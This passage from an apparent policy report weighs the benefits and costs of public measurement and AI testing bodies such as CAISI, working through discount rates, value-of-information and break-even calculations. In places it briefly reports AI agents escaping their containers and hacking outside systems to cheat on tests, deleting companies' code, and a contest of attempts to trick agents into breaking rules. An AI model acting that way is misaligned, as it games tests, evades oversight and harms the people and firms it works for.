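A more consistent error can arise when the people who choose to answer a survey differ from those who don't. In the Baldrige study, a professional association sent out the survey, and the researchers had no access to members' addresses, so they couldn't encourage people individually to respond. Few members responded, and as in the search and encryption surveys, those who did may have gained more than average.

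Extrapolation multiplies that error. Suppose the respondents to a survey employ 5% of an industry's workers and report benefits of $10 million. Dividing by 5% gives $200 million for the whole industry. If other firms gained only a quarter as much per worker, the true figure is

$10 million + ($190 million / 4) = $57.5 million

The extrapolation is then 3.5 times too high. If the respondents had employed half the workers, the same difference between firms would have made it only 1.6 times too high. The encryption study's respondents employed less than 1% of the workers in some sectors, so its largest ratio deserves much less confidence than TREC's.

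Refusing to extrapolate usually makes the ratio too low, as with the encryption study's 29 to 1.

### Whose benefits and costs count

Better measurement can help several companies in a supply chain. In Link and Scott's fibre-optic example, NIST helps instrument makers calibrate their products. Component makers use the instruments, communications companies buy the components, and customers use the resulting network. Each group may benefit, but analysts often reach only the companies that deal directly with NIST. Leaving out the other groups' benefits usually lowers the ratio.

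The two semiconductor studies from 2008 counted only savings in companies' research. The study of STEP, the standard for exchanging product data, counted the value of having the standard sooner but not any improvement in its quality. The three studies' ratios of 6, 9 and 8 would probably have been higher if the analysts had been able to measure the other benefits.

An analyst who includes more of the supply chain can also count a benefit twice. Suppose a better component is worth an extra $2 million to a communications company, which pays the component maker $1.5 million more for it. If the component costs no more to make, the maker gains $1.5 million and the buyer gains $0.5 million, for a total benefit of $2 million. An analyst who added the maker's $1.5 million to the full $2 million would get $3.5 million.

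Some studies of public spending include multiplier effects, the further jobs and sales created when staff and suppliers spend what they earn. NIST says its studies left these out. The White House Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to leave them out in *Circular No. A-94 Revised* (1992), its guidance on benefit-cost analysis, because it assumes that the workers and equipment would otherwise have been in use elsewhere. Counting multiplier effects would raise the ratio without showing that the measurement work was more useful.

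Leaving private spending out of the costs also raises the ratio. If a programme costs the government $10 million, costs companies another $10 million to adopt, and produces $60 million in benefits, the ratio is 6 when only government spending is counted and 3 when company spending is included.

| Treatment of private costs | Calculation ($m) | Ratio | Net present value ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add them to public costs | 60 / (10 + 10) | 3 | 40 |
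| Subtract them from benefits | (60 − 10) / 10 | 5 | 40 |
| Ignore them | 60 / 10 | 6 | 50 |

Private costs can be added to public costs, which measures the return on everyone's spending, or subtracted from the benefits, which measures users' net gain per public dollar. The second ratio can help a government choose between programmes when its budget is limited. Both methods give the same net present value, but their ratios are not comparable. Leaving out private costs that the programme caused is a mistake. According to Link and Scott, the NIST studies they reviewed include industry's costs in supporting the programmes. The later encryption study included only NIST's spending.

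Taxes create another cost because they change how much people work, save and invest. The 1992 circular describes this as a net loss to society. If raising each dollar of tax cost the economy an extra 25 cents, the ratio in the five-year example would fall from 2.05 to 1.64. Neither the search study nor the encryption study included this cost, so their ratios are somewhat too high in this respect.

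Link and Scott warn readers not to compare ratios directly across studies, because the studies make these choices differently. Studies vary in whether they count benefits to one group in a supply chain or to three, and in whether they extrapolate from the people surveyed to an industry. Ratios of 113 for sulphur and 4 for cholesterol therefore don't show that the sulphur work was 28 times as valuable per dollar. Link and Scott recommend that each study describe the benefits it couldn't measure, so that readers can judge what is missing.

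HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, reported concerns in its *Green Book Review 2025* that people put too much emphasis on benefit-cost ratios when judging public projects.

### Official discount rates

A higher discount rate lowers the ratio of a programme whose costs come before its benefits. The NIST studies use the 7% rate from OMB's 1992 circular. OMB based that rate on private returns because public projects partly displace private investment. The circular also requires agencies to show how other rates would change the result.

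The Biden administration replaced this guidance in November 2023 with OMB's *Guidelines and Discount Rates for Benefit-Cost Analysis of Federal Programs* (2023), which set the rate for public investment at 3.1%. In an appendix, OMB (2023) started with a risk-free rate of 2.0% and added 1.1 percentage points for risk, because many public projects produce their largest benefits when the economy is doing well and people need the extra money least.

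Under the 2023 rules, an agency could have justified a discount rate below 2.0% for a project that helps most in bad times. OMB gave pandemic preparation as an example, although agencies needed OMB's approval to use a different rate. An agency could have made a similar case for AI tests meant to prevent a disaster, but not for tests that mainly help companies compare products.

In April 2025, OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) revoked the new version after 17 months and brought back the 1992 one, with its 7% discount rate. OMB published rates of 1.1% to 2.0% after inflation in March 2026, but these are forecasts of the government's borrowing costs, which agencies use for tasks such as deciding whether to lease or buy a building. OMB (2026) states that these rates do not apply to benefit-cost analysis of public investment.

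The rules for analysing regulations, which are in a separate circular, changed in a similar way. The 2023 version used a discount rate of 2%. According to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, President Trump directed OMB by executive order to bring back the 2003 version, which uses rates of 3% and 7%. The rates in this circular don't apply to decisions about how much to spend on a testing body.

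Britain starts from how people value present and future consumption. Its formula, as set out in the *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, is

r = δ + μ × g + L

Here δ is people's preference for having benefits sooner, which the Treasury sets at 0.5%. The expected yearly growth in consumption per person, g, is 2%. The number μ describes how quickly an extra pound loses value as people become richer, and the Treasury sets it at 1. L is a 1% allowance for catastrophic risks. The result is

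0.5% + 1 × 2% + 1% = 3.5%

HM Treasury's discount rate was 3.5% in June 2026, when Freeman and Groom completed *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), an independent review for the Treasury. The rate falls to 3.0% for years 31 to 75 and to 2.5% after that. Until 2003, the Treasury based its rate on the return that the money could have earned in the private sector, much as the American circular does.

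Differences in the discount rate matter most for benefits that last for decades. A $10 million programme that produces $1 million a year for 30 years has a ratio of 1.24 at the current American rate of 7%, 1.84 at the British rate and 1.93 at the American rate from 2023. If the programme instead produces $5 million a year for five years, the ratios are 2.05, 2.26 and 2.28. A voltage standard may resemble the 30-year programme, but most AI tests will be useful for less time, so the discount rate should affect their ratios less.

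### How long an AI test stays useful

How long a test stays useful makes a much larger difference. The table below uses the same $10 million cost and $5 million yearly benefit but varies how many years the benefit lasts.

| Useful life | Ratio at 7% | Ratio at 3.5% | Yearly benefit needed to break even at 7% ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.47 | 0.48 | 10.7 |
| 2 years | 0.90 | 0.95 | 5.5 |
| 3 years | 1.31 | 1.40 | 3.8 |
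| 5 years | 2.05 | 2.26 | 2.4 |
| 10 years | 3.51 | 4.16 | 1.4 |

With a two-year life, the programme loses money at either rate. It would need benefits of $5.5 million a year to break even, more than twice as much as with a five-year life. A short-lived test can still be a good investment if its annual benefits are large enough.

The Institute for Progress expects CAISI's tests to run for many years before they need major updates. Some public benchmarks have become outdated much faster. When OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, in August 2024, the best system it reported solved about a third of them. By November 2025 the best models solved about four fifths, and the benchmark had lost much of its ability to distinguish between them. Secret tests may last longer because developers can't train models on the questions, but they can still become too easy as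 models improve.

A test can still have some value after the best models pass it. If it measures whether a model can carry out a dangerous task, officials may want to know when cheaper or downloadable models reach the same level. They can also use it to check whether a developer's safeguards stop users from getting help with that task. But rerunning the test on each new leading model would add little, because officials would expect the model to pass.

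The methods for measuring how much an AI system helps people could remain useful through many generations of models, even if researchers have to write new tasks every year. These methods include recruiting suitable participants, assigning them fairly to groups with and without the system, and deciding how to score their work. An analyst should therefore estimate separately how long the method, the tasks and the results for each model will stay useful. A report on one model may lose its value within months if users move to a newer one, but people can keep running a downloadable model for years, so a report on it may stay useful longer.

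Benefits may also decline gradually. If the $5 million yearly benefit halves each year, it falls to about $0.3 million in the fifth year. At 7%, the five years of benefits are worth $8.6 million and the ratio is 0.86. This is close to the result for a test that keeps its full value for two years and then becomes useless.

Updates can extend a test's life, but they cost money. If the laboratory spent $3 million on new tasks at the end of the second and fourth years, and this kept the benefit at $5 million throughout, then

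Costs: $10 million + $3 million / 1.07² + $3 million / 1.07⁴ = $14.9 million

Benefit-cost ratio: 20.5 / 14.9 = 1.4

The updates would be worthwhile, since the ratio without them would be 0.90. However, an analyst who counted five years of benefits but left out the cost of the updates would report 2.05.

Link and Scott found that some of the NIST studies predicted future benefits, while others counted only past ones even though companies still relied on NIST's work. Stopping at the date of the study usually lowers the ratio. It would lower the ratio less for an AI test that was already obsolete, because there would be few later benefits to leave out.

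### Comparing firms instead of asking them

Nearly all these ratios rely on people's opinions about what would have happened without a programme. Economists can instead compare the actual performance of firms that used it with that of similar firms that didn't. In its simplest form, the statistical model that Link and Scott describe is

P = a + b × U + other factors + error

P measures the firm's performance, such as its sales or research spending. U is 1 if the firm used the programme and 0 if it didn't. The other factors might include the firm's size and industry. The estimate of b is the difference in performance between users and non-users after adjusting for those factors.

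In a 2000 study that Link and Scott summarise, Busom applied a model of this kind to 154 Spanish firms that carried out research in 1988, about 45% of which received public support for it. Busom found that taking part in the programme increased firms' own research effort. This is evidence against crowding out, but research spending is a cost, so an analyst would also need to know what the extra research produced to calculate a benefit-cost ratio.

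The UK's National Measurement System, a group of publicly funded laboratories, offers another possible comparison. An analyst could compare firms that buy its services with similar firms that don't. The difficulty is that successful firms may be more likely to buy precise measurements in the first place. Suppose customers' sales grow by 6% a year and other firms' sales by 4%. The services appear to add 2 percentage points. But if the customers were already growing by 5% before they used the laboratories, while the others were growing by 3.5%, the calculation becomes

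(6% − 5%) − (4% − 3.5%) = 0.5 percentage points

Comparing changes removes differences that existed all along, but not new ones. A firm might start buying calibrations because it has just invented a promising product, and if its sales would have grown faster even without them, then even 0.5 points is too high.

Spillovers cause the opposite error: if non-users also benefit from a programme, comparing them with users understates its value. A firm that has never dealt with a national laboratory may still use its published methods or buy parts from a supplier that does. This matters especially for infratechnology, which is meant for wide use.

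Mohsin suggests comparing projects that scored just above and just below the cut-off for a research grant. If the scores differ by only a point or two, the projects are probably of similar quality, so later differences are more likely to result from the money. But the result applies mainly to projects near the cut-off and may be wrong for the best ones. Agencies would also need to track rejected applicants, which they rarely do.

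The agenda came from a February 2026 workshop with more than 50 participants and sets out eleven research questions on the returns to public research. Mohsin thinks the counterfactual may be the hardest of them and makes it one of three early priorities, along with measuring social benefits and collecting better data. She also argues that the choice of discount rate is partly a question of values, which better data can't settle.

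It would be difficult to study CAISI's effect by comparing firms, because only a few companies develop the most capable models and several already take part in its tests. A narrower experiment might work if more developers volunteered for an extra test than CAISI could handle. The centre could choose among them at random and later compare how many serious flaws the tested and untested developers had repaired. This would measure the effect of testing on repairs, but not the value of the harm those repairs prevented.

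Economists can also look for effects on a whole country. Link and Scott describe production functions, which relate output to labour, equipment and technical knowledge. An analyst can add the number of technical standards in force to the function and estimate how output per worker changes as it grows. For example, suppose standards increase by 4% a year, and the model links each 1% increase to 0.1% more output per worker. Standards would then account for 0.4 percentage points of annual growth in output per worker, or a fifth of the total if that growth were 2% a year.

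Such a result would not show that standards caused a fifth of growth. New industries need new standards, so growth can increase the number of standards. Better technology can also raise both productivity and the number of standards. Any two figures that rise steadily for decades tend to be correlated, even when neither affects the other.

A simple count of standards also gives an important electrical safety standard the same weight as one that hardly anyone uses. Even a reliable estimate of the effect of all standards would not give the return on one government laboratory, because companies and private standards organisations do much of the work.

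## Putting a value on information about AI risk

Most of the benefits in NIST's studies are costs that industry avoided. Security testing is instead supposed to prevent harm to people outside the AI industry. Two methods are meant to put a value on that. Value of information is the expected gain from making a decision with a test result instead of without it. Break-even analysis is used when nobody can estimate the benefit, and calculates how large it must be to cover the programme's cost.

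### What developers' costs leave out

The firms in NIST's studies could estimate what better measurements were worth because errors usually cost them money. If an AI model helps someone attack a hospital, the developer may lose some business, but the hospital and its patients bear most of the loss. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* (2026), several AI agents recently broke out of their containers and hacked outside systems to cheat on their tests.

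Suppose a government test saves a developer the $2 million it would have paid an outside tester. The test also leads the developer to fix a flaw that attackers would have used to cause $500 million of damage to other companies. A survey of developers would count only the $2 million. Surveying the other companies wouldn't help much, because they don't know about an attack that never happened.

The earlier formula, Benefit = R + (V − S), can include this damage. The $2 million is R, the private spending that the public test replaces. If the outside tester would have missed the flaw, the $500 million belongs in V − S, the value lost by using a worse substitute. This loss is hard to estimate. Leech and colleagues could use yearly surveys to value avoided data breaches, but no such record exists for an epidemic that someone started with an AI system's help.

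### A test is worth something only if it could change a decision

Take an invented model that has a 2% chance of being dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of $10 billion. Holding the model back costs $300 million in lost benefits, whether or not it is dangerous, and prevents the whole loss. Without a test, the expected costs are

Release: 2% × $10 billion = $200 million

Hold back: $300 million

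Without a test, releasing the model is the better choice. With a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, the decision-maker holds back every model the test flags and releases the rest.

| Model and result | Probability | Decision | Cost if this happens ($m) | Expected cost ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, flagged | 1.6% | Hold back | 300 | 4.8 |
| Dangerous, not flagged | 0.4% | Release | 10,000 | 40.0 |
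| Safe, flagged | 4.9% | Hold back | 300 | 14.7 |
| Safe, not flagged | 93.1% | Release | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | | 59.5 |

The expected cost falls from $200 million to $59.5 million, so the test is worth $140.5 million. That is the most anyone should pay for it, including the cost of any delay. If testing delayed every release at a cost of $82 million, as in the earlier example of a model with a short commercial life, $58.5 million would remain for the test itself.

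About three quarters of the flagged models are safe, but holding them back is still right because releasing a flagged model has an expected cost of about $2.5 billion. Counting false alarms would make this test look poor even though it is very valuable.

If nobody would hold the model back whatever the result, the expected cost stays at $200 million and the test is worth nothing. If there is a 50% chance that someone would act on a warning, the test is worth half of $140.5 million, or about $70 million. A perfect test, which caught every dangerous model and never flagged a safe one, would be worth $194 million if someone were certain to act on its warnings. Improving the test may therefore do less good than making sure somebody responds.

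The value also depends on what people believed beforehand.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Best choice without the test | Expected cost without the test ($m) | Expected cost with the test ($m) | Value of the test ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Release | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 1% | Release | 100 | 37.3 | 62.8 |
| 2% | Release | 200 | 59.5 | 140.5 |
| 3% | Either | 300 | 81.8 | 218.3 |
| 5% | Hold back | 300 | 126.3 | 173.8 |
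| 10% | Hold back | 300 | 237.5 | 62.5 |
| 15% | Hold back | 300 | 300 | 0 |

The test is worth most at 3%, where releasing the model and withholding it are equally good choices and a little evidence can settle the decision. At 0.1%, a warning would probably be a false alarm, so releasing the model is still the better choice. At 15%, a good result isn't reassuring enough to justify a release. At 5% and 10%, the benefit comes from releasing safe models that would otherwise be withheld, so an evaluation body can be valuable even if it never finds a dangerous model.

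### Developers' incentives and their own tests

A developer that bears only part of the loss may ignore a warning that society would want it to follow. Suppose the developer in the first example would pay $1 billion of the $10 billion loss but the whole $300 million cost of holding the model back. After a warning, releasing the model would cost the developer about $246 million on average, which is less than $300 million, so it would release the model even though the expected loss to everyone is about $2.5 billion. The test would be valuable only if the government could stop the release or customers would punish the developer.

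Now suppose the developer already has an equally good test and does act on the results. The expected cost is then $59.5 million before the government does anything, and a government test that makes the same mistakes would not reduce it.

If the two tests make their mistakes independently, the government's test catches 80% of the dangerous models the developer missed, which lowers the expected loss by $32 million. It also holds back more models, most of them safe, at an expected cost of $14.9 million. The second test is therefore worth about $17 million, an eighth of its value as the only test. Real tests probably fall between these cases, since evaluators share many methods. A government test that uses secret information about weapons is more likely to catch what a developer missed than one that repeats a public benchmark.

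A cheap precaution can also replace much of the value of a test. Suppose a $50 million safeguard would prevent 90% of the expected loss from a dangerous model. Without any test, the best choice is to put the safeguard on every model, at an expected cost of

$50 million + 10% × $200 million = $70 million

With the test, the developer needs the safeguard only on flagged models, and the expected cost is about $59 million. The test now saves only about $11 million. Tests are worth most when the alternative is an expensive precaution, such as delaying a release for months.

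A weak test can do harm if people trust it too much. Suppose careful monitoring after release, at negligible cost, would halve the loss from a dangerous model to $5 billion. The expected cost without a test is then $100 million. Now suppose a new test catches only 20% of dangerous models, still wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, and leads the developer to stop monitoring any model that passes. The expected cost rises to about $176 million. A developer that understood the test's limits would have kept monitoring the models that passed.

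All these results depend on knowing how often the test is right. Analysts can measure this for an ordinary laboratory test by running it on many samples with known properties. But evaluators have few models they know could cause a disaster, so the figure used in place of 80% in a real calculation would be partly a guess.

### How much risk must a testing body remove?

Break-even analysis needs fewer guesses. If a programme prevents a loss with some probability, it covers its cost when

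Cost = loss × reduction in probability

The largest budget that IFP has proposed for CAISI is $84 million a year. Against a possible loss of $100 billion, the required reduction is

$84 million / $100 billion = 0.00084 = 0.084 percentage points a year

The centre would therefore have to prevent one such disaster in about 1,200 years of work. The table gives the reduction needed for other budgets and losses, in percentage points a year.

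| CAISI's yearly budget | $1 billion loss | $10 billion loss | $100 billion loss | $1 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million (2026 appropriation) | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| $27 million (2027 request) | 2.7 | 0.27 | 0.027 | 0.0027 |
| $84 million (IFP's proposal) | 8.4 | 0.84 | 0.084 | 0.0084 |

Whether a reduction of 0.084 percentage points is possible depends on how large the risk was to begin with. If the yearly probability of a $100 billion disaster is 1%, the centre has to remove 8.4% of the risk. If the probability is 0.1%, it has to remove 84%. At 0.05%, even eliminating the risk wouldn't justify the centre's budget without other benefits.

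It helps to break the reduction into the steps by which a test could prevent a disaster. The probabilities below are invented, and each applies only if the steps before it have happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| A $100 billion disaster would occur this year without the centre | 1% |
| It would come from a model that the centre tests | 50% |
| The test detects the danger | 80% |
| Nobody else would have detected it in time | 30% |
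| The developer or the government acts on the result | 50% |
| The action prevents the disaster | 70% |
| All of these together | 0.042% |

The expected benefit is $42 million, half of the $84 million budget. The centre would break even if developers or officials always acted on its warnings, or if others would have missed the danger 60% of the time. Each of the middle steps looks fairly favourable on its own, but together they reduce the risk by less than 5%, when a direct guess might easily have been 10%.

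Other costs and benefits change the required reduction. If companies spend $40 million a year on taking part in tests and making changes afterwards, the total cost is $124 million and the required reduction rises to 0.124 percentage points. If the centre also saves companies $30 million a year on their own tests, it falls to 0.094. If the disaster that the centre prevents would have happened ten years after the spending, discounting raises the original 0.084 to 0.165 at a 7% rate and to 0.114 at 3.1%.

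Break-even analysis is weak when the possible loss has no clear upper limit. Against a loss of $10 trillion, spending $84 million a year breaks even if it lowers the probability of that loss by only 0.00084 percentage points, or about 1 in 119,000. No one could tell whether a testing body had achieved a reduction that small or none at all. The same calculation would justify almost any rival programme that claimed to reduce the risk of the same disaster, so it couldn't help a government choose between them.

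### Where the loss figures come from

One way to estimate the loss is to compare AI with accidents and attacks that have already happened. Brian Jackson and David Frelinger of RAND, an American research institute, drew on past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters in an October 2025 report on what must be true for measures against AI risks to justify their costs (listed on RAND's terrorism research page, *September 11 2001 Terrorist Attacks*). Jackson (2026) recalls in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that the costs in their scenarios ranged from millions of dollars to billions or more.

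Jackson argues that damaging AI incidents far less severe than a national catastrophe may start to happen regularly. AI agents have already deleted companies' code and leaked sensitive information. Analysts could more easily measure how testing affects these incidents because they would have many cases to count. If the incidents cost the country $2 billion a year, an $84 million testing body would have to prevent 4.2% of the damage to cover its cost. After a few years, analysts could compare the incident rates of tested and untested models, although developers might submit their riskiest models for testing first, which could skew the comparison.

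For the most severe AI risks, *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026, AI Frontiers) suggests that the US government copy its yearly exercise for terrorism insurance. The government requires insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened, such as a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta or a cyberattack that disables several cloud-computing platforms.

Such an exercise would improve the loss figure in a break-even calculation, but insurers would mainly estimate what they would have to pay, and much of the damage from a disaster is uninsured. It would not show how much testing lowers the probability of a disaster. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar write in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026) that the effectiveness of legal and policy measures against catastrophic AI risks remains uncertain. They surveyed 24 American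 experts to find the most promising measures. The results can help rank the measures but don't show how well they work.

### RAND's study of research on AI trustworthiness

In March 2026 RAND published a break-even study of a major national investment in research on making AI trustworthy. RAND examined whether the investment could be justified under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs, according to Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering* (2026), a page for public discussion of the study.

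Suppose the government spends $10 billion at once on AI risk research that is useful for ten years. At a 7% discount rate, the research must produce about $1.42 billion of benefits a year to break even. It could do this by lowering the yearly probability of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.14 percentage points. It could also bring more ordinary gains, such as fewer costly errors or hospitals adopting a useful system sooner because they trust it. If those gains came to $1 billion a year, the research would need to lower the yearly probability of the disaster by only 0.04 points.

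An evaluation body's budget is far smaller, but the body may have fewer ways to produce benefits. Research can yield a safer way to build models, which developers could use for years, whereas a test result produces a benefit only if it leads someone to change a model, a release or a policy.

### Jones's model of spending on existential risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Stanford economist Charles Jones begins by comparing the risk of human extinction from AI with Covid-19. The United States lost about 4% of its economic output when people limited their activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least as large.

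His calculation relies on the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk of death by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US agencies use values of about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person.

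In the model, a typical person divides income, y, between consumption, c, and reducing the risk, x. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption now, V is the value of future life, and β reduces that value because it comes later. The risk of extinction, δ(x), falls as spending rises:

δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αx)

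Without any spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a share φ of it, and α determines how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. Each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. The risk occurs once, at the end of a ten-year period.

| Input | Main value | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of the risk that spending can remove | 50% | 0% to 100% |
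| Share of that removable risk eliminated by spending one year's GDP | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| Years until the risk occurs | 10 | 5 to 20 |

With the main parameter values, Jones finds that the best spending level is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Halving the initial risk reduces this level to 8.3%. If society can remove only 20% of the risk, it falls to 5.9%. These figures place no value on future generations. When Jones includes one future generation the size of today's population, the best spending level rises to 29.5%.

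He also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from the ranges in the table. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. The runs with zero spending mostly combined a low risk with ineffective spending.

### A problem with the 15.8%

The March 2025 version of Jones's paper seems to contain a mistake that makes these percentages far too high. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs a person about 1.58 years of income, or about $88,000 at Jones's figure of $56,000 in yearly consumption per person. In return, the risk of death falls by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million a life. The plan costs more than two and a half times what it saves, so it can't be the best choice.

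The cause appears to be that the equation for the best level of spending counts the risk reduction from ten years of spending but only one year of lost consumption. If both cover ten years, the first dollar of spending in the main case saves about 42 cents, after Jones's adjustments for age and discounting, so the best choice would be to spend nothing. The simulations use the same equation, so their average of 8.1% is also too high.

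Large spending could still be worthwhile with different inputs. With the other inputs unchanged, the first dollar would pay for itself if the initial risk were above about 2.4%. In a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. His introductory calculation doesn't have the same problem. Avoiding a 1% risk would be worth about 12% of GDP a year for ten years, but only if the spending eliminated the risk completely.

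In the abstract of his published chapter, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios. That would be more than $300 billion a year in the United States. In an interview for Stanford's business school, he said he couldn't give the exact right number (Gilson, 2026).

Even with consistent units, the answer would depend heavily on how well spending works, and Jones has no data on that. In the main case, he assumes that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk. In the simulations, he draws this share from a wide range, which is a reasonable way to show uncertainty but makes the average result depend on the range's endpoints. The model also treats all spending alike, so a dollar reduces the risk equally whether it goes to research, testing or guarding computer chips.

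### What governments should pay to prevent catastrophes

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply standard benefit-cost analysis to a specific list of measures. They try to show that the deaths of present people are reason enough to spend much more on prevention. Longtermists argue for preventing extinction mainly because it would stop vast numbers of future people from existing, but Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments can't base policy on that argument, since it would justify demanding extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

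They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They take its probability over the next 100 years from the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimates 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 17% over the century, or 1.85% over a decade. The average American's risk of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade is then about 1%.

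The proposed measures would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. The detailed estimate is $319.6 billion, most of it for preventing pandemics. It includes $122.4 billion for a national system to look for new pathogens in waterways and wastewater, and up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance.

Shulman and Thornley assume that all the measures together would lower the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They calculate the benefit to Americans as follows:

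0.1% × 5/9 = about 0.055% lower risk of death per person

0.055% × 330 million people = 181,500 expected lives saved

181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion / 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion

The benefit-cost ratio is about 1.6. Several of the assumptions are cautious. The $7 million value of a life is the lowest in the range that the US Department of Transportation uses, and the calculation puts all the costs at the start of the decade and all the benefits at the end. It also leaves out foreign lives and smaller disasters. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive, so the benefits exceed the costs even without counting anyone born later.

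The benefit-cost ratio exceeds 20 under the assumptions Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, which are a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate. The larger risk reduction alone multiplies the benefit by five.

The assumed reduction is also the weakest part of the argument. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar and acknowledge that a full defence would need more space. The measures would break even with a reduction of 0.062 percentage points, so the conclusion would hold if the true reduction were a third smaller than assumed. If it were half the assumed size, the conclusion would hold only with less cautious values for the other inputs.

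The estimated benefit also depends on the method of valuing lives. Medical researchers often compare treatments by the cost of each extra year of healthy life. Valuing each such year at $100,000, Shulman and Thornley put the benefit at $412 billion, barely above the cost. At $50,000, a threshold that researchers have used since the 1990s, the benefit would be about $206 billion and the list as a whole would not be worth its cost, though they believe many individual measures still would be. They argue that the $50,000 threshold has no principled basis and that nobody has updated it for inflation.

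For pandemics, they have a stronger argument that doesn't depend on forecasts of unprecedented events. Economists estimated that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly probability of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth

0.2% × $16 trillion = $32 billion a year

Pandemics of that severity have occurred about once a century, so the yearly risk is about 1%, and the measures, which cost less than $32 billion a year, would have to reduce it by a fifth. There is no comparable historical record of AI disasters. Shulman and Thornley describe the AI estimates as the most speculative, and note that researchers' answers in one survey changed implausibly with small changes in the wording.

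### Why these values are not the return on testing

Shulman and Thornley's ratio applies to their whole list of measures, so it reveals little about the value of any one of them. AI work accounts for about 3% of the costs they itemize. If it achieved nothing and the other measures still reduced the risk by 0.1 percentage points, the ratio would be the same. Most of their proposed AI spending would go to research on controlling AI systems, understanding how they work and devising rules for them, not to government tests.

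Applying the ratio of 1.6 to IFP's $84 million would give a benefit of about $136 million a year. This would assume that a dollar spent on testing AI models prevents as many deaths as a dollar spent on vaccines and pathogen detection, and the analysis contains no evidence for that. Jones's model doesn't provide a separate figure for testing either, because it treats all spending on risk reduction as equally effective.

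Part of the benefit of testing also depends on other people's work. Suppose researchers develop a safeguard for $30 million, and a $5 million test identifies the one model that needs it. Together they prevent an expected loss of $100 million, but neither would prevent any of it alone. The combined benefit-cost ratio is 100/35, or about 2.9. If the evaluation body claimed the whole benefit, it would report a ratio of 20, and the researchers could claim the same $100 million again. If the safeguard already existed, the test would add $100 million, but an analyst could not also credit that benefit to the research.

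A testing body can also add little even in a country that values safety highly. The $100 billion loss in the break-even example would be just as large if developers found every danger themselves, or if officials read the results too late to act. The value of avoiding a disaster limits what testing can be worth, but the return depends on how much risk the tests remove.

Evaluation bodies could collect better evidence on whether their tests change decisions at little cost. Before a test, the officials or developers who will receive the result could write down what they would do without it and which results would change their plans. Analysts could later compare these plans with what happened. People might not predict their own behaviour accurately, but the records would be more reliable than their recollections, years later, of how much a test had influenced them. If no possible result would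 change anyone's plans, the body could spend its money on a different test.

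## How evaluation and audit bodies count their own results

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute report how many models they have tested and describe flaws they have found, but neither has published an estimate of the harm this work prevented. Older American bodies that produce information have handled this problem in different ways. Congress's auditor claims about $68 in financial benefits for every dollar it spends. Pentagon leaders cut their testing office in 2025 to save money, without estimating the value of its findings. Car-safety researchers have linked crash-test ratings to drivers' risk of death, which comes much closer to measuring avoided harm.

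### What CAISI and the UK institute report

CAISI had completed at least 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Few of the results are public. NIST's list of CAISI news contains only a handful of reports on named models, most of them Chinese models with downloadable weights, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

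CAISI has also issued guidance on statistical methods for evaluations, on monitoring AI systems after release, and on preparing for incidents during training and testing. Its draft on measuring uplift is open for comment until 22 February 2027, according to NIST. Counting these documents doesn't measure whether anyone follows them.

Adam Beaumont, then director of the UK institute, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) that it had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. He also wrote that work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse had revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, and that a project with the security company Gray Swan had identified 62,000. The two vulnerability counts are not comparable. The larger one comes from a contest in which people made about 1.8 million attempts to trick AI agents into breaking their rules. It appears to count successful attempts,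 and one weakness could account for thousands of them.

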